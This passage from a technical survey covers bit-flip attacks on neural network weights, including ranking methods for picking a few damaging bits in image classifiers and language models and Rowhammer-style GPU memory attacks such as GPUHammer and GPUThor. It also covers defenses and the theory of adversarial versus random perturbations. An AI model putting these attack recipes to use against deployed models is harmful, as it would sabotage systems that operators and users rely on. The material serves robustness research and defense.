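A fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% is an AR of 75%. The measure depends on the test's chance level, so a fall from 80% to chance is an AR of 99.9% with 1,000 classes but only 69% with four. Galil and colleagues summarize a network's vulnerability in one number by averaging AR(k) over every k from 1 to some limit, such as 10.

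Attackers cannot test every combination of bit flips. An 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, has about 93 million bits, which form more than 4 × 10¹⁵ pairs and roughly 10⁹⁴ sets of 13. Hong, Frigo and colleagues estimate in *Terminal Brain Damage* that testing even every single flip in VGG16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, would have taken their computers about 942 days. Attackers therefore rank the bits and test only the most promising ones, if any.

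### Ranking by gradient

A flip changes a weight by a known amount Δ, so the straight-line approximation predicts that the loss will rise by g · Δ, where g is the weight's gradient. Suppose the gradient is −0.02 per integer step, so the loss rises as the weight falls. If the weight is 50, flipping its sign bit lowers it by 128, for a predicted rise of 2.56. If the weight is −20, the sign bit is already 1 and can only become 0, which raises the weight to 108, and the loss should fall. The best flip for −20 is the bit worth 64, which lowers the weight to −84, for a predicted rise of 1.28.

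Such large jumps make the approximation unreliable. Rakin and colleagues therefore use gradients to find candidate bit flips within each layer, then compare the layers by the loss these flips actually cause. They keep the most harmful flip and repeat the search on the damaged network.

This search takes the best flip at each step, which may not produce the best set of flips. Suppose two weights contribute 3 and −3 to a unit's output. Reversing the sign of either weight changes the output by 6, but reversing both changes nothing. Galil and colleagues saw such cancellation in image networks, where each filter is a small group of weights that detects a pattern such as an edge, so they allow at most one flip per filter.

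### Ranking by weight size and position

Galil and colleagues observe that the gradient is close to zero at the end of training, so the change in loss when a weight changes depends mainly on the curvature H, which measures how sharply the loss bends. For a change Δ in one weight, the predicted rise in loss is ½HΔ². In a floating-point format, a sign flip turns θ into −θ, so Δ = −2θ and the predicted rise is 2θ²H. If H is about the same for all the weights, the most damaging sign flips are those of the largest weights. Flipping a weight of 0.3 would do nine times as much damage as flipping a weight of 0.1.

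Curvature varies between weights, and the formula is an approximation for small changes, whereas flipping the sign of a large weight changes it by a large amount. The derivation is therefore better seen as a reason to try the rule than as evidence that it works.

The rule also considers only the first few layers, because later layers process any error made there. Galil and colleagues justify this mainly by experiment. In ShuffleNetV2, a compact image classifier whose largest weights are in its late layers, flipping the sign of the largest weight in the whole network reduced accuracy by 0.13%. Choosing the weight from the first ten layers instead reduced accuracy by 93.9%.

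A second version of the attack runs the network forward and backward once on random input and uses the resulting gradients to refine the ranking.

### Ranking within the normal range

An exponent flip that produces an enormous number may crash the program, and a simple check for unusual weights could find it. Guo and colleagues designed SBFA to avoid this. It gives each weight the score

|g| · (largest |Δ| from one flip that keeps the weight within its layer's normal range)

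If a layer's weights range from −1 to 1, turning 0.5 into 32,768 is not allowed. The largest allowed change is flipping the sign to get −0.5, which changes the weight by 1, so the score is |g|.

Since the score ignores the direction of the change, some flips with high scores should lower the loss. Guo and colleagues therefore measure the accuracy after each of the 100 most promising flips and keep the flip that leaves it lowest. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the search took about 18 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

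### Image networks

Hong and colleagues tested single-bit flips on 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. For eight small networks trained on handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every parameter in turn, so they know exactly which single flip does the most damage, at least on their test images. For larger networks they tested only exponent bits, and for the five largest they tested only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 parameters.

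Most of the 19 networks had at least one parameter in which flipping a single bit reduced accuracy by more than 90%, measured in the same relative way as AR, though the paper's introduction says that all of them did. In most networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters had a bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than 10%.

The share of vulnerable parameters is probably close to half because about half of the weights are negative. Flipping the top exponent bit of a typical weight makes its magnitude enormous. If the weight is positive, the resulting value passes through the network and overwhelms the other values, but if it is negative, the next unit usually outputs zero and stops the damage. When Hong and colleagues replaced these units with ones that let negative values through, the share rose from 50% to 99%.

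A single flip can't enlarge an 8-bit integer this much. In an 8-bit version of one digit classifier, no single flip reduced accuracy by more than 10%. But in the same year, Rakin and colleagues ruined an 8-bit ResNet-18 by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits, whereas 100 random flips reduced its accuracy by less than 1%.

Galil and colleagues found that two sign flips reduced the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, by 99.8%. Hong and colleagues, however, concluded that sign flips can't do severe damage, because they change a typical weight by at most 2. The two groups probably disagree because they tested different networks, since Hong and colleagues never flipped sign bits in their ImageNet classifiers.

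Galil and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet classifiers in all. With ten sign flips, 43 of them lost more than 60% of their accuracy, and larger networks were not clearly safer. They also compared their method with earlier ones on 8-bit classifiers. One of these was *DeepHammer* (2020), which searches by gradient but uses only bits that a particular memory chip can actually flip. Each cell gives the number of flips and the resulting AR:

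| Network | Gradient search | *DeepHammer* | Weight size | Weight size and one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5 flips, 99.7% | 23 flips, 75.4% | 8 flips, 99.7% | 1 flip, 99.4% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 3 flips, 99.8% | 2 flips, 99.8% | 2 flips, 99.8% | 2 flips, 99.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 10 flips, 90.9% | not tested | 5 flips, 99.3% | 4 flips, 99.1% |

Methods that use less information than the gradient search sometimes needed fewer flips, so the gradient search doesn't always find the smallest harmful set. The limits of real memory can also raise the number of flips needed. On ResNet-50, *DeepHammer*, which works within those limits, did less damage with 23 flips than the unrestricted gradient search did with five.

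The weight-size rule needed eight flips on this ResNet-50, compared with two in the headline result, which presumably used floating-point weights. The rule may need more flips here because it was derived for sign flips that turn θ into −θ. In the usual 8-bit format, a sign flip moves every weight by 128 steps, so large weights no longer change more than small ones.

Networks that find and outline objects in photographs failed similarly. One sign flip reduced the score of Mask R-CNN, a widely used example, from 0.38 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one photograph, a damaged version still outlined a dog accurately but mislabeled it.

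### Language models

Galil and colleagues tested three language models on 50 mathematics problems. Flipping two sign bits cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, from 78% to 0%. With only 50 problems, a score of zero doesn't rule out a true accuracy of a few percent. But the model was clearly broken, because its answers had become a single phrase repeated over and over.

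This model is a mixture of experts, which means it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Galil and colleagues suggest that damage to two experts spreads beyond the tokens that pass through them because later tokens draw on the corrupted values of earlier ones. In a related test with a single exponent flip, the model wrote gibberish from the first word, even though its first few words didn't pass through the damaged expert.

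The other two models needed more flips, and the best layers to attack differed:

| Model | Layers searched | Weight size | Weight size and one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | first five blocks | 2 flips, 100% | 4 flips, 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | first five blocks | 30 flips, 2.3% | 28 flips, 95.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | all | 14 flips, 100% | 4 flips, 95.3% |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | first five blocks | 32 flips, 100% | 17 flips, 100% |

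The Qwen3-4B result is a problem for the claim that an attacker never has to run the model. Someone who used the weight-size rule on the model's first five blocks would have flipped 30 bits with almost no effect. Without running the model, they couldn't have known that searching all the layers would work better.

Exponent flips did more damage than sign flips. One chosen exponent flip in the first five blocks took all three models to 0%.

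Guo and colleagues tested SBFA on seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on the four-choice exam MMLU and on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and counted an attack as successful if accuracy fell below chance. With 16-bit weights, one flip was enough in all 14 combinations of model and test. The same was true of 8-bit models when the attacker could flip bits in the few numbers that these models keep in floating-point form. When the attacker could flip bits only in the 8-bit integers, one flip was enough in 11 of the 14.

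Guo and colleagues tested on only 100 examples and reported the best of three runs. They also seem to have used the same examples to choose the worst flip and to measure the damage, which would make the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. This hardly matters when accuracy falls from 70% to zero, but it does for the 8-bit version of Gemma3-12B, which still scored 43% on SST-2 after seven flips. A model that guessed at random would score 43% or less about one time in ten.

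Some of the damage may be to the form of the answers, as with the zero scores discussed earlier. Guo and colleagues found flips using MMLU, then tried them on other tests. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both fell to 0% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. On ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-choice science questions, Llama fell only from 79% to 32% and Qwen from 83% to 41%. The software used for ARC-Easy normally forces a choice among the listed answers. The damaged models apparently kept some of their knowledge but could no longer express it. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that the fall in accuracy doesn't fully describe a flip's effects.

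Harmful bits were common among the top candidates. In the 16-bit models, between 8 and 53 different flips could each bring MMLU accuracy below chance. Larger models didn't consistently have fewer harmful bits.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 500 sign flips left a 1.8-billion-parameter model at 94% on SST-2. SBFA took the same model to zero with one flip. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a paper on finding and repairing flipped bits, reports that GenBFA needed three flips to take an 8-bit Llama 3 8B from 67.3% to 0%. SBFA needed one, but it may have had an advantage because it could also flip bits in the model's floating-point numbers. All these counts are upper limits on the flips needed, and a better search may lower them.

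### What access the attacker needs

To choose the bits, the attacker needs a copy of the weights. SBFA also requires a few hundred examples and enough computing power to run the model. If the developer has published the weights, these requirements are easy to meet, and the attacker can do the search on their own computer. A private network built from a public one may be exposed in the same way. Hong and colleagues examined classifiers that reused the first ten layers of a public network, and found that every parameter in those layers that was vulnerable in the public network was also vulnerable in the new classifiers.

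Changing the bits in the copy someone else is using is the harder part. Galil and colleagues list malicious software with high privileges, compromised firmware and hardware faults as possible ways to do it. An attacker with full write access could replace the whole model, so a limit of a few flips makes most sense for hardware faults, where each flip is hard to cause and to target.

Galil and colleagues also argue that flipping just a few bits makes an attack stealthy, by which they mean only that the cause is hard to trace. The damage itself can be obvious, as when a model repeats one phrase forever. Comparing the stored weights with a known good copy would reveal even one flipped bit. If the flip is only in working memory, reloading the model removes it.

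The best-known hardware fault is Rowhammer, in which heavy use of one part of a memory chip disturbs the bits stored next to it. Hong and colleagues simulated such attacks using records of real bit flips from 12 memory set-ups. Their attacker couldn't choose where the flips landed. On average, VGG16 lost more than 10% of its accuracy in 15.6 of 25 attempts, but the number ranged from 24 on a very vulnerable set-up to 1 on a much less vulnerable one.

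Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the attack on a real GPU. Their method, GPUHammer, flipped a single bit in the memory of an NVIDIA workstation card and reduced a network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The attacker's program had to run on the same card as the network. Turning on error correction stopped the attack but slowed some networks by up to 10%. NVIDIA recommended this protection to its customers.

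Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each small chunk of data. On these cards, it can repair one flipped bit per chunk and detect two. If three flip, it may "repair" the wrong bit and pass on corrupted data without warning. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* explains that earlier attacks on GPUs caused too few flips to get past this protection.

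In August 2026, the same University of Toronto group and another colleague made public GPUThor, an attack that causes many more bit flips. The Hacker News (2026), in *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, reports between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with error correction off. GPUHammer had caused about 16. With error correction on, a day-long attack on one section of a card's memory produced 11 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one silent corruption.

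One silent corruption a day gives an attacker little chance of flipping a particular bit of a particular weight, because they would need at least three flips in the same small chunk, and that chunk would have to contain the weight. Crashing the network is far easier, because each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. GPUThor can also give the attacker full control of the host computer. They could then overwrite as many weights as they liked, so the limit of a few flips would no longer apply.

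All four cards are workstation models with one type of memory, so we can infer little from these results about the large accelerators in data centres, many of which use another type. The attacker still has to run a program on the card. The researchers therefore advise operators not to share a card between customers, to restrict untrusted programs and to monitor memory error counts.

### Protecting the bits that matter most

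Hong and colleagues limited the damage a corrupted weight can do by capping each unit's output at the highest value seen on ordinary images. In AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, this reduced the share of parameters vulnerable to a single bit flip from 47% to 5% without lowering accuracy. In VGG16, 12% remained vulnerable. Caps work against enormous values, so they probably help less against sign flips, which don't necessarily produce such values.

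Multiplying the stored weights by a constant and dividing by it later gives no protection against sign flips. If the network stores a weight θ as cθ and an attacker flips the sign, dividing by c gives −θ, the same result as without the defence. Galil and colleagues confirmed this by experiment.

If only a few bits are critical, it may be enough to guard those with extra copies or error correction. Galil and colleagues used their own ranking to choose which parameters to protect, then attacked the networks with the gradient search of Rakin and colleagues. The table shows the average AR for up to ten flips:

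| Network | No protection | 0.001% of parameters protected | 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

According to the paper, protecting 1% of the parameters nullifies the attack on every network tested, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy with that protection. The result is impressive for the other three networks, given how few parameters were protected.

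It is less clear how well this defense would work against an attacker who knows which parameters are protected and searches the rest. Guo and colleagues tested something similar on Llama 3.1 8B by excluding from the search one component of an early layer that held many of the critical bits. They still found 18 bits elsewhere, any one of which reduced accuracy to near zero when flipped. A defender would have to repeat the search many times to find all such bits, and only formal verification could prove that none remained.

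*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) protects a larger share of the network without using more memory. It measures how sensitive each layer is and applies an error-correcting code to the high-value bits of the most sensitive layers. It stores the check bits in the lowest bits of the less sensitive layers, where small changes have little effect.

The code divides the protected weights into groups and can repair only a limited number of errors in each, for example four. A gradient-guided attack tends to hit neighbouring weights, so it can overload a few groups. In a test on ResNet-18, 500 flips overloaded 22 groups, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.1%. Rahaman and colleagues then used a secret key to shuffle the weights among the groups. The same 500 flips caused at most three errors in any group, and accuracy after correction was 94.9%, with only 10% of the weights protected.

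SANAI also worked against attacks on language models. A version of the SilentStriker attack reduced the MMLU accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 70% to 37% with 160 bit flips, and correction restored it to 70%. When Rahaman and colleagues ranked layers by weight size alone, they missed the small layers that the attacks target, and the model collapsed as if unprotected. A ranking that also used gradients found those layers.

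An attacker who knows the code can try to put more errors in one group than the code can handle. On a small language model without the secret shuffle, the attacker needed about 600 flips to match the damage of a 26-flip attack. With the shuffle, an attacker without the key did no lasting damage even with 1,300 flips. Most of these tests assume that the layers holding the check bits stay intact, but an attacker might target those layers too.

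The protection failed on some networks. ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet stayed at 1.5% accuracy after 500 flips, even though the code repaired every protected group, because flips in the unprotected 90% of the weights were enough to ruin it. Two compact networks reached only 64% and 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with a stronger code. Networks with 4-bit weights are also hard to protect this way because they have too few unimportant bits to hide the check bits in.

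## Why does random perturbation usually do so much less?

Most of a random perturbation points in directions that barely affect the loss, and the rest is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. An attacker who knows the gradient can make every small change raise the loss. This advantage grows with the number of inputs or parameters, but it shrinks when a few stored bits affect the loss far more than the rest.

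### How much of a random direction counts

Suppose a network has d inputs and a random perturbation has length 1. The squares of its d entries add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average. A random perturbation is equally likely to point in any direction, so the square of its component along the gradient is also 1/d on average. The component itself is typically about 1/√d in size, and it can be positive or negative. As long as the straight-line approximation holds, a random perturbation therefore typically changes the loss about 1/√d times as much as a perturbation of the same length along the gradient.

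The linear cat classifier from earlier has 10,000 inputs and weights of 0.01 or −0.01. If each input moves up or down by 0.05 at random, each move raises or lowers the score by 0.0005. Most of these changes cancel. The sum of 10,000 random signs is typically about √10,000 = 100 in size, so the score moves by about 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05. The worst perturbation moves it by 5, 100 times as far.

The cat photograph has a score of 2, so to cause an error, random signs would have to move the score 40 times as far as they typically do. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is below 1 in 10³⁴⁷. The attacker needs only one gradient to find an error that no feasible number of random attempts would produce.

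The factor is √d for an L2 budget, whatever the weights are. With an L∞ budget, it is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which reaches √d only if all the weights have the same magnitude. If only 100 of the 10,000 weights were nonzero, and those had equal magnitude, the factor would be 10. The attacker therefore gains most when many inputs each have a small effect.

### From straight boundaries to curved ones

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers. They compared two lengths, averaged over the data. One, r, is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The other, R, is the greatest length at which a random perturbation changes the answer with probability at most q. Their theorem gives:

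√d / √(2 ln(2/q)) ≤ R/r ≤ √d / √(1 − 12q)

To have a q = 1% chance of changing the predicted class, a random perturbation has to be between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times as long as the worst-case one, where d is the number of input dimensions. The theorem behind these bounds assumes two classes, L2 lengths, noise that is equally likely to point in any direction, and q below 1/12. When d is large, the normal approximation gives a more exact figure of about 0.43√d.

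They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with each image scaled to length 1. Worst-case perturbations needed an average length of 0.08 to change the classifier's answer, and random ones needed 0.97, about 12 times as much. With d = 784 pixels, 0.43√d is also about 12. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72, less than the length random perturbations needed. Two classifiers with curved boundaries had similar ratios of about 11 and 10.

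*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the theory to curved boundaries and to partly random noise, where the attacker finds the worst perturbation that combines m randomly chosen directions. This is random noise when m = 1 and an ordinary attack when m = d, the input dimension. The attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted one.

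In the cat example, an attacker limited to 100 random directions and the same L2 length could move the score by about 0.5. Removing 99% of the directions therefore reduces the attack's effect by only a factor of 10, so noise can be mostly random and still dangerous.

For curved boundaries, the proof requires the boundary between two classes to be smooth and very flat. At every point on the boundary, a ball touching that point must fit on each side, with a radius at least 5d/m times the distance from the input to the boundary. With m = d/100, the radius must be at least 500 times that distance. For completely random noise, the proof requires an even flatter boundary.

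The researchers couldn't measure this flatness directly in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices. The boundaries looked nearly straight except where several classes met. They also tested the √(d/m) rule on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images each. For values of m from d/4 down to d/100, the average length needed was at most 10% above the prediction. This is good evidence for the rule on those networks, although the comparison did not include completely random noise.

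### Untrained convolutional networks

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the distance to the nearest error also depends on √d in many convolutional networks. If the weights are random, a perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d is usually enough to change the network's answer for an input x, and a single gradient step finds such a perturbation.

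In a random linear classifier, for example, the weights are unrelated to the image, so only about 1/√d of the image's length lies along the direction that determines the answer, and removing that small part changes the answer.

For convolutional networks, with high probability, the output at x is at most a in absolute value and its gradient has a length of at least C. The gradient also changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from x, so its length stays at least 2C/3 there. Following the gradient for that distance changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign. The constants a and C don't grow with the number of input values, d, but the length of a typical image grows like √d. For an image with 150,528 values, √d is about 388, so the perturbation is about 1/388 as long as the image, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

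Here, "most" means that the result holds for at least 95% of random draws of the weights. The theorem also assumes:

- normally distributed weights, two classes and a fixed number of layers
- layers that don't become much wider from one to the next
- a large input with values no greater than 1 in size, most of them not close to zero
- units with a smooth response, which excludes the common units that output zero up to a threshold

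Training makes the weights depend on the data, so the proof doesn't cover trained networks. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experiments on trained networks with many designs and image sizes. Attacks became easier as the number of inputs grew. It remains unclear whether this comes from the geometry of the data or from the way people design networks.

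### What random testing can miss

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured how often random testing would have revealed a weakness that an attack had found. They attacked each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the successful attack. The random columns show the share of vulnerable images for which at least one of the 2,000 perturbations caused an error. The first three rows are medians over classifiers that each separate two classes.

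| Test images | Vulnerable to attack | Random, 2 times | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

Random testing was least effective on ImageNet, where the images have by far the most pixels. This fits the theory, in which the chance that a random perturbation crosses a nearby flat boundary falls exponentially with d.

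The failures on small images are more common than a linear model predicts. For a linear classifier with CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, at least one of 2,000 random perturbations, each ten times as long as the shortest harmful one, would cause an error on about 0.003% of images, but the measured figure was 40.6%. The attack may have missed the shortest harmful perturbations, which would make the measured ratios of random to shortest harmful length too small, or the decision boundaries may curve towards the image in other directions.

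If 2,000 random perturbations cause no errors, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of such perturbations do. This bound is useful if the real threat is random, such as sensor noise. It doesn't limit the damage from the worst perturbation, because the most damaging perturbations could be too rare for random sampling to find.

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which random testing works well. If typical inputs get closer to the boundary as d increases, the chance that a random perturbation crosses it stays fixed. Such a classifier would be too sensitive to be very useful. If the boundary instead stays a small distance from typical inputs, the classifier looks far more reliable under noise, even though an attacker can still cross that distance easily.

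### When random changes do serious damage

The √d argument applies only where the loss is roughly linear. Curvature can make random changes more harmful because its effects don't cancel as the linear ones do. Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters, and changing any one of them by t raises the loss by 0.01t + 0.005t². With random signs and t = 0.01, the linear parts sum to about 0.01, positive or negative, and the curved parts add 0.005. The worst choice of signs raises the loss by about 1. With t = 1, random signs raise the loss by about 50 and the worst signs by 150, which is only three times as much.

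This may partly explain why Sun and colleagues needed random weight changes only about ten times larger than chosen ones to do similar damage to their image classifiers. Those networks have roughly 21 million weights, so √d is over 4,000.

Bit flips can also weaken the contrast between random and targeted damage, because some bits matter far more than others. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. They ran 500 trials, with each bit having a 0.03% chance of flipping. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials, but in 26 it rose above 100, which they counted as catastrophic, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

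Each trial probably flipped about 200,000 bits, since the tested layers hold around 85 million weights. Liu and Chen then replayed the flips from some of the catastrophic trials one at a time, and found some that ruined the model on their own. In the cases they traced, the flipped weights all multiplied the same internal value. That value reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so an error in one of those weights had about 30 times the usual effect on the layer's output.

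If single bits caused all 26 failures, about 180 critical bits among roughly 680 million would explain the failure rate. Testing one random flip at a time would then take about four million attempts, on average, to hit one. Repeated trials with many flips are a much better way to discover that such bits exist, but they may still miss the worst one.

Quantization can also concentrate the damage in a small share of the parameters. Quantized networks usually store a few parameters at higher precision, such as biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) compared random flips in these parameters with random flips in the 8-bit weights. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a single flip lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points in the high-precision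 parameters and zero in the 8-bit weights.

A flip can change a 32-bit integer by about two billion steps, compared with at most 128 for an 8-bit one. The errors also spread further. In the same network, a flip in the high-precision parameters typically changed 54% of the internal values by more than a tenth, while a flip in the 8-bit weights changed 1%. Flips in high-precision parameters also did much more damage in four language models.

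The 8-bit weights hold up to 99.8% of the parameter bits in the image networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested. At that share, a flip chosen at random from the whole network would land in the fragile, high-precision parameters only about once in 500 attempts, so a test that reported the median damage would make the network look safe. CoarseHammer, the attack in their paper, targets those parameters and accepts any flip within them. An attacker gets most of the advantage from knowing which group of parameters to hit, even when picking the bit within that group at random.

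Random testing is therefore more informative if researchers sample each type of parameter separately and report the worst results as well as the average. Even this can't replace a search, because Rakin and colleagues found that a few chosen bit flips can ruin a network that 100 random ones barely affect.

### Do errors in noise and attacks share a cause?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that nobody should be surprised by small harmful perturbations, given how many errors classifiers make on noisy images. Suppose the noise added to each pixel has standard deviation σ, and a linear classifier then gets a share μ of the noisy images wrong. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is:

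distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 and an error rate of μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away, so a 1% error rate at that distance implies an error more than 20 times closer. With only three inputs, a typical noisy version would be 0.17 away, which is closer than the nearest error.

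Ford and colleagues tested this formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. The classifier trained against attacks deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that applies to any network. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy versions of an image wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of those noisy versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This limit holds for error regions of any shape, and is reached when the boundary is flat. The five classifiers they tested were already near it, so making noisy images much harder to attack would require fewer errors in noise. However, the theorem does not directly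 limit the distance from a clean image to its nearest error.

If the two problems share a cause, training against one should help with the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *PRBench* that this works well in only one direction. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise changes each pixel by up to 0.03, and the noise column counts only images that the network classified correctly without noise.

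| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under random noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | about 0% |
| Against projected gradient attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 46.3% |

Training with noise more than halved the error rate on noisy images but gave no protection against the attack. The linear formula predicts something similar. If every image had the average error rate, lowering that rate from 2.4% to 0.9% would move the nearest error only about 20% further from the image. Ford and colleagues trained with much stronger noise and saw a moderate improvement against attacks, but noise that strong is hard to learn. One of their networks reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images and only 77.5% on noisy test images.

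Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two are independent. They divided accuracy on altered images by accuracy on clean ones and averaged this score over ten alterations, including blur, rotation and loss of contrast. Training on all ten raised the average from 0.85 to 0.97, but raised the score under a projected gradient attack only from 0.00 to 0.01. Training against attacks left the average at 0.84 or 0.85.

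That average combines large changes in both directions. Training against attacks raised the score for Gaussian noise from 0.81 to between 0.91 and 0.96, and lowered the score for reduced contrast from 0.87 to between 0.73 and 0.78. Ford and colleagues also found that this training helped with noise and hurt with fog and contrast. "Independent" therefore seems too strong for noise, but reasonable for ordinary image changes taken together.

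The MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks is an exception to the shared-cause account. It resists small adversarial perturbations but does no better under random noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to its decision boundary, which is far from flat.

Some theorists argue that the distribution of images makes successful attacks unavoidable. In certain high-dimensional distributions, any region that contains a modest share of the points is close to nearly all of them, a property called concentration of measure. If images were distributed like this, a small change could turn almost any image into one the network misclassifies, even if the network made few errors overall.

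*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) tested this on real image collections and concluded that concentration isn't the only reason for the vulnerability. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) reached a stronger conclusion with a better estimate. It estimates that on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, concentration alone would still allow more than 93% accuracy under attack, while the best defended classifier on RobustBench reaches 75.3%. The method shows that a suitably placed set of errors could exist, but not how to train a classifier that has it. The result doesn't contradict the theorem that Ford and colleagues use, because that theorem depends on the distribution of the added noise, not the distribution of the images.

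## How does it differ from finding the smallest change that causes an error?

A maximum-damage attack maximizes the damage from a perturbation of a fixed size. A minimum-norm attack finds the smallest perturbation that causes a fixed amount of damage, usually one wrong answer. Both can produce the same measurements if all that matters is whether a classifier's answers are right, but they give different information when it matters how bad the output is.

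### The two problems

For an input x with true class y, the two problems are:

Maximum damage: maximize D(δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Minimum norm: minimize ‖δ‖ over all δ for which the classifier's answer to x + δ is not y

In the linear cat classifier from earlier, moving every input by s in the worst direction lowers the score by 100 × s. The clean score is 2, so a shift of 0.02 brings it to zero, the boundary between "cat" and "not cat". A minimum-norm attack stops just past this boundary. A maximum-damage attack with a budget of 0.05 uses all of it and lowers the score to −3. The probability of "cat" is about 0.5 after the first attack and about 0.05 after the second.

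Both attacks push the inputs in the same direction here. In a deep network they may not, because the nearest class boundary can lie in a different direction from the point with the highest loss within the budget.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* is the best-known source for a third version, the penalty form. In it, Carlini and Wagner (2016) look for small perturbations that produce a chosen wrong class:

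minimize ‖δ‖ + c · h(x + δ)

The function h is zero or less exactly when the attack has succeeded, and the constant c sets the weight given to success relative to keeping the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner use this form because a search can't easily handle the condition that the answer must be wrong, but it can follow the gradient of a penalty. Their most effective h is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, set to zero once the target has the highest score.

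In the linear example, this means minimizing s + c · max(0, 2 − 100s). Until the score reaches the boundary, each unit of s adds 1 to the first term and subtracts 100c from the second. If c is below 0.01, the best choice is to change nothing, and if c is above 0.01, it is s = 0.02.

A larger c would do no harm in that example, but it can in real searches. When Carlini and Wagner tried different values on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations became larger. They explain that with a large c, the first steps move toward causing the error and ignore the perturbation's size. They therefore use 20 rounds of binary search to look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, this gave a perturbation within 5% of the smallest they found with any c.

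The choice of h also affects the length of the perturbations, which were about 25% longer on average with cross-entropy than with the score difference. The gradient of cross-entropy was roughly half a million times larger at the nearest error than at the clean image, so no single c worked for the whole search.

### When one answer gives the other

Chan teaches that all three forms give the same optimal value once their parameters are matched, but this needs some care even for a linear classifier. His penalty has no cut-off at zero, so in the cat example the attacker would minimize s + c(2 − 100s), which is linear in s. The best s is therefore either zero or as large as the pixel range allows, except at c = 0.01, where every s is equally good. No value of c makes 0.02 or 0.05 the unique best s.

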